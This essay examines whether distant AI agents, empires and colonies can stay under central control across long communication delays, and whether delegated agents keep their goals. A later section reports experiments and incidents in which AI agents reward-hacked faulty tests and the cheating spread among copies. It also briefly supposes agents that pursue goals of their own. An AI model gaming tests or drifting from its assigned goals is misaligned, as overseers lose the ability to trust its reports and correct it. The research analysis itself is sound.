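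Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, identifies exactly which tasks avoid the dilemma. Roughly, they are tasks where new information can add to an earlier answer but never contradict it. In Hellerstein's example, three voters choose between two candidates. Once two ballots for the same candidate have arrived, any site can announce the winner, since the third ballot can't change the result. But before a site can announce a final "no majority" after one ballot for each, it has to close the polls, which requires coordinating with whoever might still vote.

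The same distinction applies to laws. "A ship may land once two inspectors have approved it" can be applied as soon as both approvals arrive, provided that inspectors can't withdraw them. "A ship may land if nobody has objected" is much harder to apply, because an objection could always be in transit. A government of distant settlements could avoid a lot of delay by writing its rules in the first form. It couldn't write every rule this way, because two people can't both own the same plot, and somebody has to decide between competing claims.

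### What slow messages did to empires

Many past governments issued orders that took months to arrive. In March 1775, Edmund Burke told the British Parliament that distance was weakening its hold on America: "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution". War broke out the next month. But Burke accepted that large empires were possible. He observed in the same speech that the Ottoman sultan could not govern Egypt and Arabia as he governed Thrace, and kept his authority at the centre by relaxing it at the borders.

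Empires also spent heavily on faster messages. The historian Daniel Headrick describes how Roman couriers used a network of roads and relay stations, and Inca runners used 40,000 kilometres of footpaths. China and the Mongols had similar systems. These cut *T*, but only to days or weeks for the more remote provinces.

Sandberg's military condition is similar to the feedback model's. An empire fails if a province can raise an army or dig in before troops from the capital arrive. He adds that an empire can avoid this by giving power to local governors, who can respond quickly. Rome stationed legions in its frontier provinces and lasted for centuries. But a force strong enough to put down a revolt without help from the capital is also strong enough to lead one. In AD 69, provincial armies backed three of the four men who reigned as emperor.

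Spain governed much of the Americas for about three centuries, although an exchange of letters could take most of a year or longer. In *Authority and Flexibility in the Spanish Imperial Bureaucracy* (1960), the historian John Leddy Phelan described one way it coped. An official who received an unsuitable order could declare that he obeyed but did not execute it, and appeal to the king while the order was suspended. The crown also reviewed officials' conduct when their terms ended. These reviews came far too late to correct mistakes, but officials who expected them had a reason to behave. The feedback model leaves out this deterrence, which can work across a long delay if punishment is likely and the official cares about the future.

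Chartered companies gave their distant agents even more freedom. The Dutch East India Company could wage war and make treaties in Asia, months of travel from its directors in the Netherlands. In *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (1996), the sociologist Julia Adams argued that the directors kept reasonable control while their agents had few other options, and lost it when the rise of the English company gave those agents another route for private trade and profits. The agents' incentive to cheat had changed, even though the distance from Amsterdam to Java was the same.

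Data on unauthorised conquest allow a more systematic test. Nicholas Anderson's *Push and Pull on the Periphery* found that people on the periphery started nearly a quarter of important cases of great-power expansion without authority from the capital. This was most likely when leaders had little control over their agents and little fear of the consequences. In his data since 1816, territorial gains were also significantly more likely to be unauthorised where the territory had no link to the global telegraph network.

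That is what one would expect if delay weakens control, but it is only a correlation. Places without a telegraph were probably also less known to the capital and less important to it. Failed attempts rarely appear in the historical record, so the data leave them out and can't show how often agents with slow communications disobeyed. The agents were also usually enlarging the empire, so leaders who accepted a conquest they had not ordered had lost control of the decision but had not lost any territory.

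The telegraph comes close to a natural experiment, because it cut delays from months to hours while much else about colonial government stayed the same. Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, summarises the usual view among historians that the telegraph replaced control after the fact with control that could prevent trouble. An opinion piece in The Hindu credits the telegraph with helping Britain defeat the Indian uprising of 1857 and bringing the administration of India under closer control from London.

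Faster messages alone did not give the centre a better understanding of events. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* explains that the first British envoys in Japan acted completely independently, because instructions took two to three months to arrive and the Foreign Office knew little about the country. By 1871 London could send them orders almost instantly, but it still understood Japanese politics much less well than they did. In the feedback model, this corresponds to a shorter delay but still poor knowledge of *x* at the centre.

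The empire's opponents also made use of the telegraph. *Of Codes and Coda*, Lahiri Choudhury's study of telegrams from about 1850 to 1920, includes Indian nationalists' ways of subverting imperial control. The lines were an obvious target too, as they would be for the enemies of any centre that relies on fast correction. During the Quit India movement of 1942, according to The Hindu, Congress party supporters cut the lines that connected colonial outposts.

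Britain then lost most of its empire in the two decades after 1945, when London could reach its governors by cable or telephone within hours. War debts, nationalist movements and changed opinion at home mattered much more than the speed of messages. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 although Moscow could telephone every republic's capital. Spain's American empire had survived long delays for three centuries and began to collapse after Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808. The speed of messages evidently did not by itself determine whether these empires lasted.

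### Force weakens with distance too

Even a well-informed centre may be unable to deliver enough force. The economist Kenneth Boulding analysed this in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), using what he called the loss-of-strength gradient: the amount by which a power's usable strength falls with each unit of distance from home. In the simplest version, a power with strength *H* at home and a gradient *g* can bring to bear at distance *d*:

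strength = *H* − *gd*

Two equally strong powers with the same gradient *g* are evenly matched halfway between their capitals. If one is stronger by an amount Δ, the point of balance moves towards its rival by Δ/(2*g*). Cheap transport makes *g* small, so the same advantage moves the boundary much further, possibly all the way to the weaker power's capital. Better transport therefore favours a single dominant power, while a steep gradient lets several survive. A power can also flatten its own gradient by keeping forces at forward bases, but that again means trusting whoever commands them.

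A distant centre can deliver less force, as Boulding's gradient describes, and it needs more because the trouble grows during the delay, as the feedback model describes. Physical force also travels much more slowly than a message. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, after the 4.4 years it took for news of the trouble to reach Earth. With this total delay of about 48 years, the shortest doubling time that the centre can correct in the simple model rises from six years to 33. A centre that could correct distant trouble only by sending ships could stop almost no revolt that grew within a human lifetime, unless it had sent the ships in advance.

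### How much delay can a society bear?

Henson's answer in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* depends on how fast the members of the society think. He imagines uploaded humans who run a million times faster than people do now. By his figures, they would experience a wait of two months for a reply from the Moon and 2,169 years for one from the far side of the Earth's orbit. He doubts that a single polity could last with a response time of two thousand years.

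His figure for the Earth's orbit is much too high. Light needs about 2,000 seconds to cross the orbit and return, which is about 63 subjective years at a millionfold speed-up. At that speed-up, a reply from the Moon would take one month. A 63-year delay is long, but it is a weaker reason to think that a civilisation around one star must split. His figure for a spacecraft ten light-years away, 20 million subjective years, is correct and supports his point much better.

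Henson takes two subjective seconds as the longest tolerable delay in a conversation. At a millionfold speed-up, that would confine a community to a sphere about 300 metres across. He thinks such a sphere, placed deep in the ocean for cooling, could house 28 million minds on its surface. Each tenfold increase in speed would cut the maximum population by a factor of 100. These limits apply to a community whose members can all talk to one another as if by telephone. They don't apply to a state, since Burke's Britain and imperial Spain had no such communication. One reader of the essay commented that expansion doesn't require organisation, because a community that kept producing offshoots could still fill the universe, though with "squabbling fiefdoms".

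The feedback model gives a more useful version of Henson's question because its answer depends on the product of delay and growth rate. Sandberg notes that nothing changes if a controller and the thing it controls speed up equally. However, signals between them still can't travel faster than light. A political movement that doubles every month among humans might double every 43 minutes among minds a thousand times faster. Earth could still correct such a movement on Mars, though only just when Mars was furthest away. Among minds ten thousand times faster, the movement would double about every four minutes, and for nearly all of the year Earth could not correct it. A revolt that needed factories or ships would speed up less than one that needed only persuasion or software, since machinery can't move a thousand times faster just because its operators think faster.

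The long lives of the old empires therefore give only limited reassurance about a future centre. Their messages travelled slowly, but their rebels were slow too, because they had to march and eat. For a society that ran a million times faster, the three years that Magellan's expedition spent out of touch would pass in about 95 seconds. In that time, light can reach a point 14 million kilometres away and return, which is far beyond the Moon but only about a quarter of the distance to Mars at its closest.

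## Does a large system have to create agents that decide for themselves?

A centre that can't correct distant trouble in time has to leave something on the spot that can act without it. That something could be quite simple. Suppose the owner of a water plant on Mars lives on Earth and could leave any of four things in charge when the ice at the drilling site might run out:

| Left in charge | What the owner chooses beforehand | When the ice runs out |
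|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | A few responses to expected events | It switches off the drill |
| Copy with a policy set in advance | An action for every situation on a long list | It moves the drill to the next site on the list |
| Subagent with a delegated goal | The result: so much clean water a day | It looks for another source, such as water bound in minerals |
| Agent with goals of its own | Nothing it will reliably stick to | It may keep the remaining water for a project the owner never wanted |

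Delay only prevents the owner from reading each report and then choosing each action. Any of the four could act without waiting for a reply. When NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, its signals took about 14 minutes to reach Earth and the descent took about seven, so the rover was on the ground before its controllers heard that it had entered the atmosphere. A program written beforehand was enough to land it. Perseverance, a later rover, has slightly more freedom because it can find its own way around rocks to a destination that people have picked.

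A subagent may have a great deal of freedom and still pursue only the centre's goals. It is therefore easier to show that distant parts of a system need freedom than to show that they need goals of their own.

### Why a centre delegates

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that delay creates a need for local decisions at very different scales. Their examples include signals crossing a computer chip, drones in combat and rovers on Mars.

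A centre may also have too little capacity to take in everything its parts report, even if the reports arrive instantly. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a headquarters has *N* similar local managers but can process information about only *K* of their operations. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and *α* is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to be more efficient if:

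*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 managers who could each produce half the value alone, a coordination gain of about 1.5-fold is enough to guarantee that central ownership wins if headquarters can process everything. If headquarters can process only a tenth, the guarantee requires a 15-fold gain, although central ownership might still win with less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* greatly, because models can read and search far more material than a human executive. But *N* also rises as a system grows, and the result depends on the ratio of *K* to *N*.

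Some knowledge never reaches the centre in a usable form. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) used this as an argument against central economic planning. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a good manager knows which machine is idle this afternoon. Official statistics lose such facts because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, and should learn about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, the rise in its price is enough to make its users use less of it. Prices from Earth would reach Alpha Centauri 4.4 years late, but a colony there that can't import tin has little use for Earth's tin price.

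Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI undermines much of Hayek's case, since machines can record and transmit a lot of what only local people used to know. They trace the trend to the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to give away samples. They predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers. But they accept that even if machines made every decision, light-speed delay and unforeseeable events would keep some decisions local.

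Over interstellar distances, a report could contain everything Hayek's shipper knew and still be too old to use. But the centre can also send software outward. Mrs. Fields could have installed its whole system in every shop, and a centre on Earth could send Alpha Centauri a copy of its decision-maker along with everything it knew at the time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that local control may become practical where it wasn't before if headquarters can hand over its knowledge.

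### What gets lost between layers

A centre with too many parts to supervise can put managers in between, and the managers may need managers too. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson worked out what this costs. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If that fraction is *a* at each handover, then after *h* handovers the control that remains is:

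*A* = *a*^*h*

If each layer carries out 90% of what it is told, only about 59% (0.9⁵) of the original instruction is carried out after five handovers. An organisation in which every manager supervises ten people would have five handovers at 100,000 workers. One more layer would multiply the workforce by ten but its useful output by only nine. Output per worker keeps falling as layers are added, and eventually the extra workers cost more than they produce. Williamson thought this was the basic reason why firms don't grow without limit.

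Managers who supervised five people each would have more time for each person. But instructions would then need about seven handovers to reach the same workforce, and each handover would have to convey 93% of the instructions, instead of 90%, for as much to get through overall.

Williamson wrote that control loss would occur even if subordinates had exactly the same objectives as their superiors, in a passage that *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes at length. He drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments on retelling. In one of them, eighteen people in a chain each redrew the previous person's picture, which began as an owl and ended as a recognisable cat. The 2015 paper adds time to Williamson's model, runs simulations and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than his, that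 every organisation, hierarchical or not, ends up in a state where its leaders know too little even to diagnose what is going wrong.

Other economists doubt that control loss limits size at all. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, by Goubko and Mishin, reviews several later models. In one, by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, a firm's ability to grow depends on how it monitors its staff. In another, by Yingyi Qian, profits keep rising with size despite control loss. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, control loss may or may not limit size, depending on which reasonable parameter values are used. Williamson's arithmetic is correct, but the 59% assumes that *a* stays constant as an organisation grows, which is an open question.

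AI could probably remove the retelling problem, because computers copy files exactly and a centre could send every layer the original instruction. Reports travelling upwards are more difficult. If the centre can't read everything that a million sites produce, something has to summarise it, and the summary may leave out an important fact. Fewer layers would help. Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, finds in a model that hierarchies tend to become flatter as speed matters more, if specialisation brings large gains. But a flatter hierarchy gives each manager more subordinates and less time to supervise each one.

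### Can the centre decide everything in advance?

Hayek conceded that central planning would be much easier if detailed plans could hold for long periods, because economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". A centre might therefore delegate nothing and send each distant site a complete policy, which lists every situation the site might meet and the best action in each. If the centre could write such a list, following it would work as well as deciding on the spot.

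The list soon becomes impossibly long. Three hundred yes-or-no observations have about 10⁹⁰ possible outcomes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The centre has to send a compact rule instead, and a compact rule that covers every case will look something like "do whatever best serves this goal, given what you have seen". A copy that follows this rule is carrying out a policy set in advance, but it is also a subagent with a delegated goal. The distinction only matters when the policy is simple enough for the centre to foresee what the copy will do.

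A simpler policy will have gaps. Suppose it fails in a share *q* of situations, because nobody foresaw them, and works in all the others. A subagent free to depart from it would get the unforeseen situations right with probability *p*, but would also spoil a share *e* of the ordinary ones. If all mistakes cost the same, discretion is better only when:

*qp* > (1 − *q*)*e*

If the policy fails in 1% of situations and the subagent handles half of those correctly, giving it discretion improves results only if it mishandles fewer than about 0.5% of the cases the policy would have got right. If the policy fails in 30% of situations, that limit rises to about 21%. A spacecraft descending through a well-measured atmosphere is close to the first case, while a settlement that has to cope with its inhabitants' politics for a century is much closer to the second.

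Identical copies could coordinate to some extent without messages, because each can predict the others. Two copies of a program that receive the same inputs will make the same decision, if any randomness in them also matches. A copy on Earth could work out what a copy at Alpha Centauri would do by considering what it would do itself. The two could also divide up the nearby stars to explore, if they had agreed on a rule before separating. But if the distant copy finds something unexpected, the copy on Earth won't know for 4.4 years. Until then, its predictions will be wrong wherever the discovery affects the other's decisions, and the distant copy will have to decide for itself how to respond.

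*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies review every piece of code and handle every negotiation according to a single vision, and none of them has private interests that conflict with the company's. The firm would be extremely centralised by today's standards, but even if it worked as imagined, it would still delegate decisions to 30,000 copies, each acting on information that most of the others had never seen.

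The AI researcher Beren Millidge has made a more general argument of this kind. He argues that human organisations eventually lose the advantages of size because their members coordinate badly and pursue their own interests, and that AIs might avoid most of these problems. AIs could exchange their internal states directly at terabytes a second, whereas people manage about one word a second, so Millidge expects communication to be a negligible burden for an AI organisation the size of a large company. He hopes, but has not demonstrated, that such an organisation would be free from internal conflict. He thinks several rival AIs are more likely than a singleton, because the weaker ones could form coalitions against the leader.

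Millidge's figure is plausible inside a data centre, but it falls sharply over long distances. In April 2024 NASA's laser link with the Psyche spacecraft sent test data at 25 megabits a second over 226 million km, about the average distance to Mars. At that rate, sending one terabyte would take almost four days. Better equipment could shorten the transfer, but not the signal delay. AIs on Mars might well work together very well and still have to settle most urgent questions without Earth.

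### When several AI agents beat one

Developers of AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps on their own) already have to choose between one decision-maker and several. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a research task, assigns parts of it to subagents working in parallel, and combines their findings. A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 models as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. The multi-agent system found the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing the list among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

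Much of this advantage came from using more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a typical single agent used about four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic judged the multi-agent arrangement a poor fit for tasks where all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work, which at the time included most coding.

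The lead agent couldn't steer its subagents once they had started and had to wait for all of them to finish, as a centre would with a distant site. Its first instructions therefore mattered a lot. In an early version, it asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This is the kind of control loss Williamson described, and it occurred among agents with no apparent motive to disobey. Anthropic reduced it by having the lead agent specify each subagent's objective, output format, suitable tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

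Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed the advantage of extra work by giving single agents and teams the same computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Some teams had a central coordinator, some consisted of peers who debated, and in others the agents worked in isolation and the system simply joined their answers together. The table gives each team's success rate relative to a single agent's on five of the six sets of tasks:

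| Task | Single agent's success rate | Central coordinator | Debating peers | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Finding information online | 32% | about the same | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory. Both took no effort to look up, so only the third agent did anything necessary. On the sixth set of tasks, which involved typing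 commands to operate a computer, teams with a coordinator did 19% worse than a single agent.

A coordinator did limit the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues measured how far mistakes multiplied through the agents' work, with a single agent counting as 1. Isolated agents scored 17.2, debating peers 7.8 and coordinated teams 4.4. But coordinated teams succeeded only about as often as peers or single agents. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, their success rate was 46.3%, compared with 47.7% for peers and 46.6% for single agents. Only the isolated agents were clearly worse, at 37.0%, so having an agent check the work seems to matter more than whether that agent is in charge. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error spread had no significant effect on performance.

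The study's most robust result was that extra agents helped less when a single agent was already good. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others tended to make results worse. The models dated from 2025 and newer ones are much stronger, so a team is probably less useful on these tasks now, though it may still help on harder ones.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications together used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, and more as teams grew further. This finding concerns token use, so a larger team might still be worthwhile. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which he made the same point about adding people.

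The agents in these experiments could message one another almost instantly, so the results can't show how a team would perform across a long delay. But a coordinated team in Kim and colleagues' tests sent about eleven messages per task, and sending those one after another between Earth and Alpha Centauri would take 48 years. A team spread over that distance would have to split its work into parts that hardly depend on each other, as in the financial analysis, or keep each task at one site. Either way, the people or AIs at each site would make nearly all the decisions during the work.

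### Discretion without separate goals

The need for local discretion therefore depends on conditions at the site as well as its distance from the centre. A relay station in empty space could probably run on a fixed program for centuries. Where events are hard to foresee and need a response before the centre can reply, the centre has to allow some discretion or accept that the site will often fail.

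None of these arguments requires the local agent to have different goals from the centre. Hayek's argument is about who has the knowledge, and delay affects loyal agents as much as disloyal ones. Williamson's losses occur even among people who agree completely about their goals. Separate goals might still arise by accident, through faulty training or experience at the distant site, but that would be a failure of delegation rather than something the centre needed to build in.

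A large system may not need to build agents with broad, long-term goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler proposed that very advanced AI could take the form of many separate services. Each would do a bounded task, such as designing a component or translating a text, with limited time and resources. Developing new services would itself be a set of such tasks. The whole could be extremely capable without any single agent having to pursue an open-ended goal.

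Drexler's proposal is easiest to apply where somebody is nearby to choose the next task and settle conflicts between services. Human settlers at Alpha Centauri could do that themselves. A site with no people would need either a local AI with a fairly wide mandate or instructions from Earth. Earth could assign a new task based on the results of the last one only once every 8.7 years. If the AI's mandate lapsed unless Earth renewed it after reading the AI's latest report, the mandate would have to last at least that long.

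## Will distant agents keep the goals they were given?

Even a renewable mandate is useful only if the AI that holds it keeps its goals between renewals. Goal drift, a change over time in what an agent or its copies pursue, could begin with a copying error, something the agent learned, or the influence of other agents. Some writers think engineers could make drift so rare that it would hardly matter, while others think no large system can avoid it.

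### Tight control and loose control

In the 2010 LessWrong exchange, the commenter who compared subagents to military units argued that tight control makes subagents worse at their jobs, while loose control lets them act against the centre's wider goals. The commenter concluded that no singleton could escape the principal-agent problem.

Another participant replied that ant colonies mostly avoid this problem. On this view, people are disloyal agents because evolution shaped them to compete as individuals, and a designer could leave that selfishness out. The first commenter answered that even an animal's body has disloyal parts, such as cancers and immune cells that attack healthy tissue.

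Cancer is a weak example of an unavoidable problem. It begins with changes to a cell's DNA, and engineers already copy software far more accurately than cells copy genes. As someone in the exchange pointed out, a species whose genes never changed could not adapt to new surroundings, which is a reason evolution has not eliminated copying errors. Species also differ in how well they suppress cancer. Elephants have many more cells than people but die of cancer less often, and they carry about 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene that people have only one copy of.

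The strictest design in the exchange was a probe with three copies of all its instructions in read-only memory. It would periodically wipe the rest of its memory, keep no long-term records, and destroy itself if it found a fault in the instructions. Such a probe would hardly ever drift, but it couldn't learn from experience. The commenter described it to show how much adaptability a singleton would have to give up.

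### How accurately can a goal be copied?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), makes the most detailed case that institutions run by AIs could stay faithful to their goals. Human institutions drift from their purposes partly because their members die and successors reinterpret what they left behind. An institution run by AIs could store its goals digitally and correct any errors. It could also keep copies of the original AIs and run them again whenever a question arose about what they had wanted. The paper concludes that, without outside interference, such institutions could probably pursue a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

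The arithmetic of copying supports them. Suppose each settlement sends a copy of its AI to the next star, and each copying has a chance *u* of introducing a change that nobody detects. After *n* successive copyings, the share of lines still intact is (1 − *u*)ⁿ:

| Chance of an undetected change per copying | Intact after 1,000 copyings | Intact after 10,000 copyings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
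| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.999% |

With stops ten light years apart, 10,000 copyings would be enough to cross the galaxy.

An error rate of one in a billion is easy to achieve for stored data. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and the receiver can reject any copy that doesn't match it. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random error would go undetected about once in 10⁷⁷. The receiver can then use redundant copies to repair the damage. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at a given point, a majority vote is wrong there about three times in a million. With five copies, the figure is about one in 100 million.

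These figures depend on errors occurring independently in each copy. A bug in the checking software could affect every site at once, and a saboteur could replace both the file and its checksum. Accurate copying also preserves any mistake in the original goal.

### Agents that learn

Today's AI models hold knowledge and goals together in their weights, so training that teaches a model about its new surroundings may also change what it pursues. If the goals were stored separately, protecting that store might be enough to preserve them. A probe that has to found a settlement in an unfamiliar place can't learn what it needs to know and still be identical to a stored original.

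Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's stored originals offer a partial answer, because an original could judge the decisions of a descendant that had learned. Suppose that after 50 years at Alpha Centauri an AI wants to cut off a settlement's water, and the stored original objects. Either the AI's goals have drifted or it knows something the original doesn't, perhaps that the water is contaminated. The original can't tell which until someone briefs it. The briefing is a kind of learning too, and the AI under suspicion may write it. The check is much stronger if the original can test the water itself.

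Nobody knows how often such reviews would miss a serious change. If they missed one such change per thousand handovers, the top row of the table would apply, however good the checksums were.

### How cheating spreads among identical agents

Even an agent whose weights never change may behave differently after reading what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

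Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code specially to pass a test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents in teams could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. In most experiments, the record marked each entry as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

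| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Even in the first round, when the record was empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team members cheated.

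Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

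The experiments show that a perfect copy can behave very differently from its original while matching its checksum. They also lend some support to the 2010 idea of wiping a probe's memory. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes.

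This kind of contagion would take years to travel between Earth and Alpha Centauri, but a bad habit could still spread through all the agents at either end within hours. Delay would also hold up corrections. By the time a warning from Earth arrived, a local checker could have been accepting a cheat for almost nine years. Vaid's results suggest that warnings work less well once a cheat has been accepted. After an honest agent's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already recorded as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%.

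These results are less direct evidence about whether agents keep their goals. Agents often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted, as in "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable", so many may have thought they were doing what was wanted. The experiments lasted a few rounds, used only programming problems and included no long delays. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Behaviour also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a centre could reduce the danger by choosing carefully which model to send.

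Similar behavior has spread among agents outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that fraudulent mathematical proofs spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board, but notes that the strength of the effect is unclear because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

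### Do values wear out?

Wolf Tivy's 2023 essay in Palladium argues that a value can lose its meaning as the world changes, even if its wording stays the same. A checksum could not detect this kind of drift. Tivy's example is liberty, a clear idea in eighteenth-century America that became ambiguous partly through its own success. An AI with orders to protect people would face the same difficulty once human minds could run as software. One copy of the AI might count an upload as a person while another did not, and both could believe they were following their orders exactly. A court on Earth could settle the question within months, but copies in different star systems might act on opposite answers for years before either learned of the disagreement.

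Tivy's conclusion that stable values are impossible is too strong. Some goals are much less vulnerable to change than others. "Keep this archive readable" would still be clear after changes that made "protect liberty" too vague to follow. A designer could also name a judge for unclear cases. If every site put the same question, with the same evidence, to an identical stored copy of the original, they would all get the same answer. That answer might be bad, but it would not cause the sites to diverge.

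Tivy also argues that people and institutions hold together only while they face resistance from outside. On this view, a singleton has no rival, so its internal factions would compete with one another and eventually fight, even if they agreed on ultimate values. The Roman historian Sallust similarly blamed Rome's civil strife on the destruction of Carthage, its last great rival. But Tokugawa Japan is a counterexample. The shoguns kept the country mostly at peace for over two centuries with little threat from abroad, partly by making regional lords leave their families in the capital as hostages. Their regime fell once it did face a foreign threat, 15 years after American warships arrived in 1853.

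Agents that really shared their ultimate goals would also have much less to fight over. Suppose two copies disagree about how to use a star system, and each thinks its own plan would produce a value of 1 and the other's plan a smaller value *v*. If half the system yields half the value, an even split is worth (1 + *v*)/2 to each copy. A war with even odds that destroys a fraction *d* of everything is worth (1 − *d*)(1 + *v*)/2, so splitting is better however low *v* is. If one copy betrayed the other and took its half, the betrayed copy would still expect *v*, whereas a human faction usually gets far less from its rival's success.

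Copies therefore seem to come into serious conflict only if they have begun to care about their own share, which is already a form of goal drift, or if they suspect each other of it. Suspicion may be the harder problem over long distances, because neither copy can know how the other has changed since its last message.

### What Löb's theorem forbids

Tivy's third argument is that mathematical logic prevents any system from fully verifying itself. The most relevant result is Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for any formal system *T* at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic. If *T* proves the statement "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* also proves *X*.

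A reasoner that uses a formal system *T* would like to trust all of *T*'s proofs, including those it hasn't found yet. But by Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true" only when it can already prove *X*. If *T* could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

The difficulty for delegation appears when an AI on Earth wants to build a successor for Alpha Centauri, and both will act only on proofs in *T*:

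1. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor in advance, the parent must prove that any action with such a proof really is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this about a particular action only if *T* can already prove that action safe.
4. The parent therefore has to approve the successor's actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

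LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it builds similar or better versions of itself, which then do the same. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found ways around part of the problem. They constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent could prove that it was justified in activating the next, and no agent's proving power fell below a set level. The mathematician Nik Weaver explains their work in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) and adds another solution. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

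An agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs doesn't face the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Their theorem assumes that an agent knows what its future self will find best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if the agent can only estimate this. The estimation error carries through to the final result without growing, but it remains a problem unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* also reports a limited result for agents that can't finish every calculation. A commenter there proposed an easier target, in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI it trains can become very powerful.

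Tivy wrote in 2023 that this research had failed, and it has made some progress since. The agents it describes are still idealised, and a centre could not use its theorems to certify a trained neural network. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of advance guarantee, but that is no reason to expect a successor to drift from its goals. People delegate to one another without such a guarantee, and a centre can still compare two files bit by bit or prove that a particular program has a particular property.

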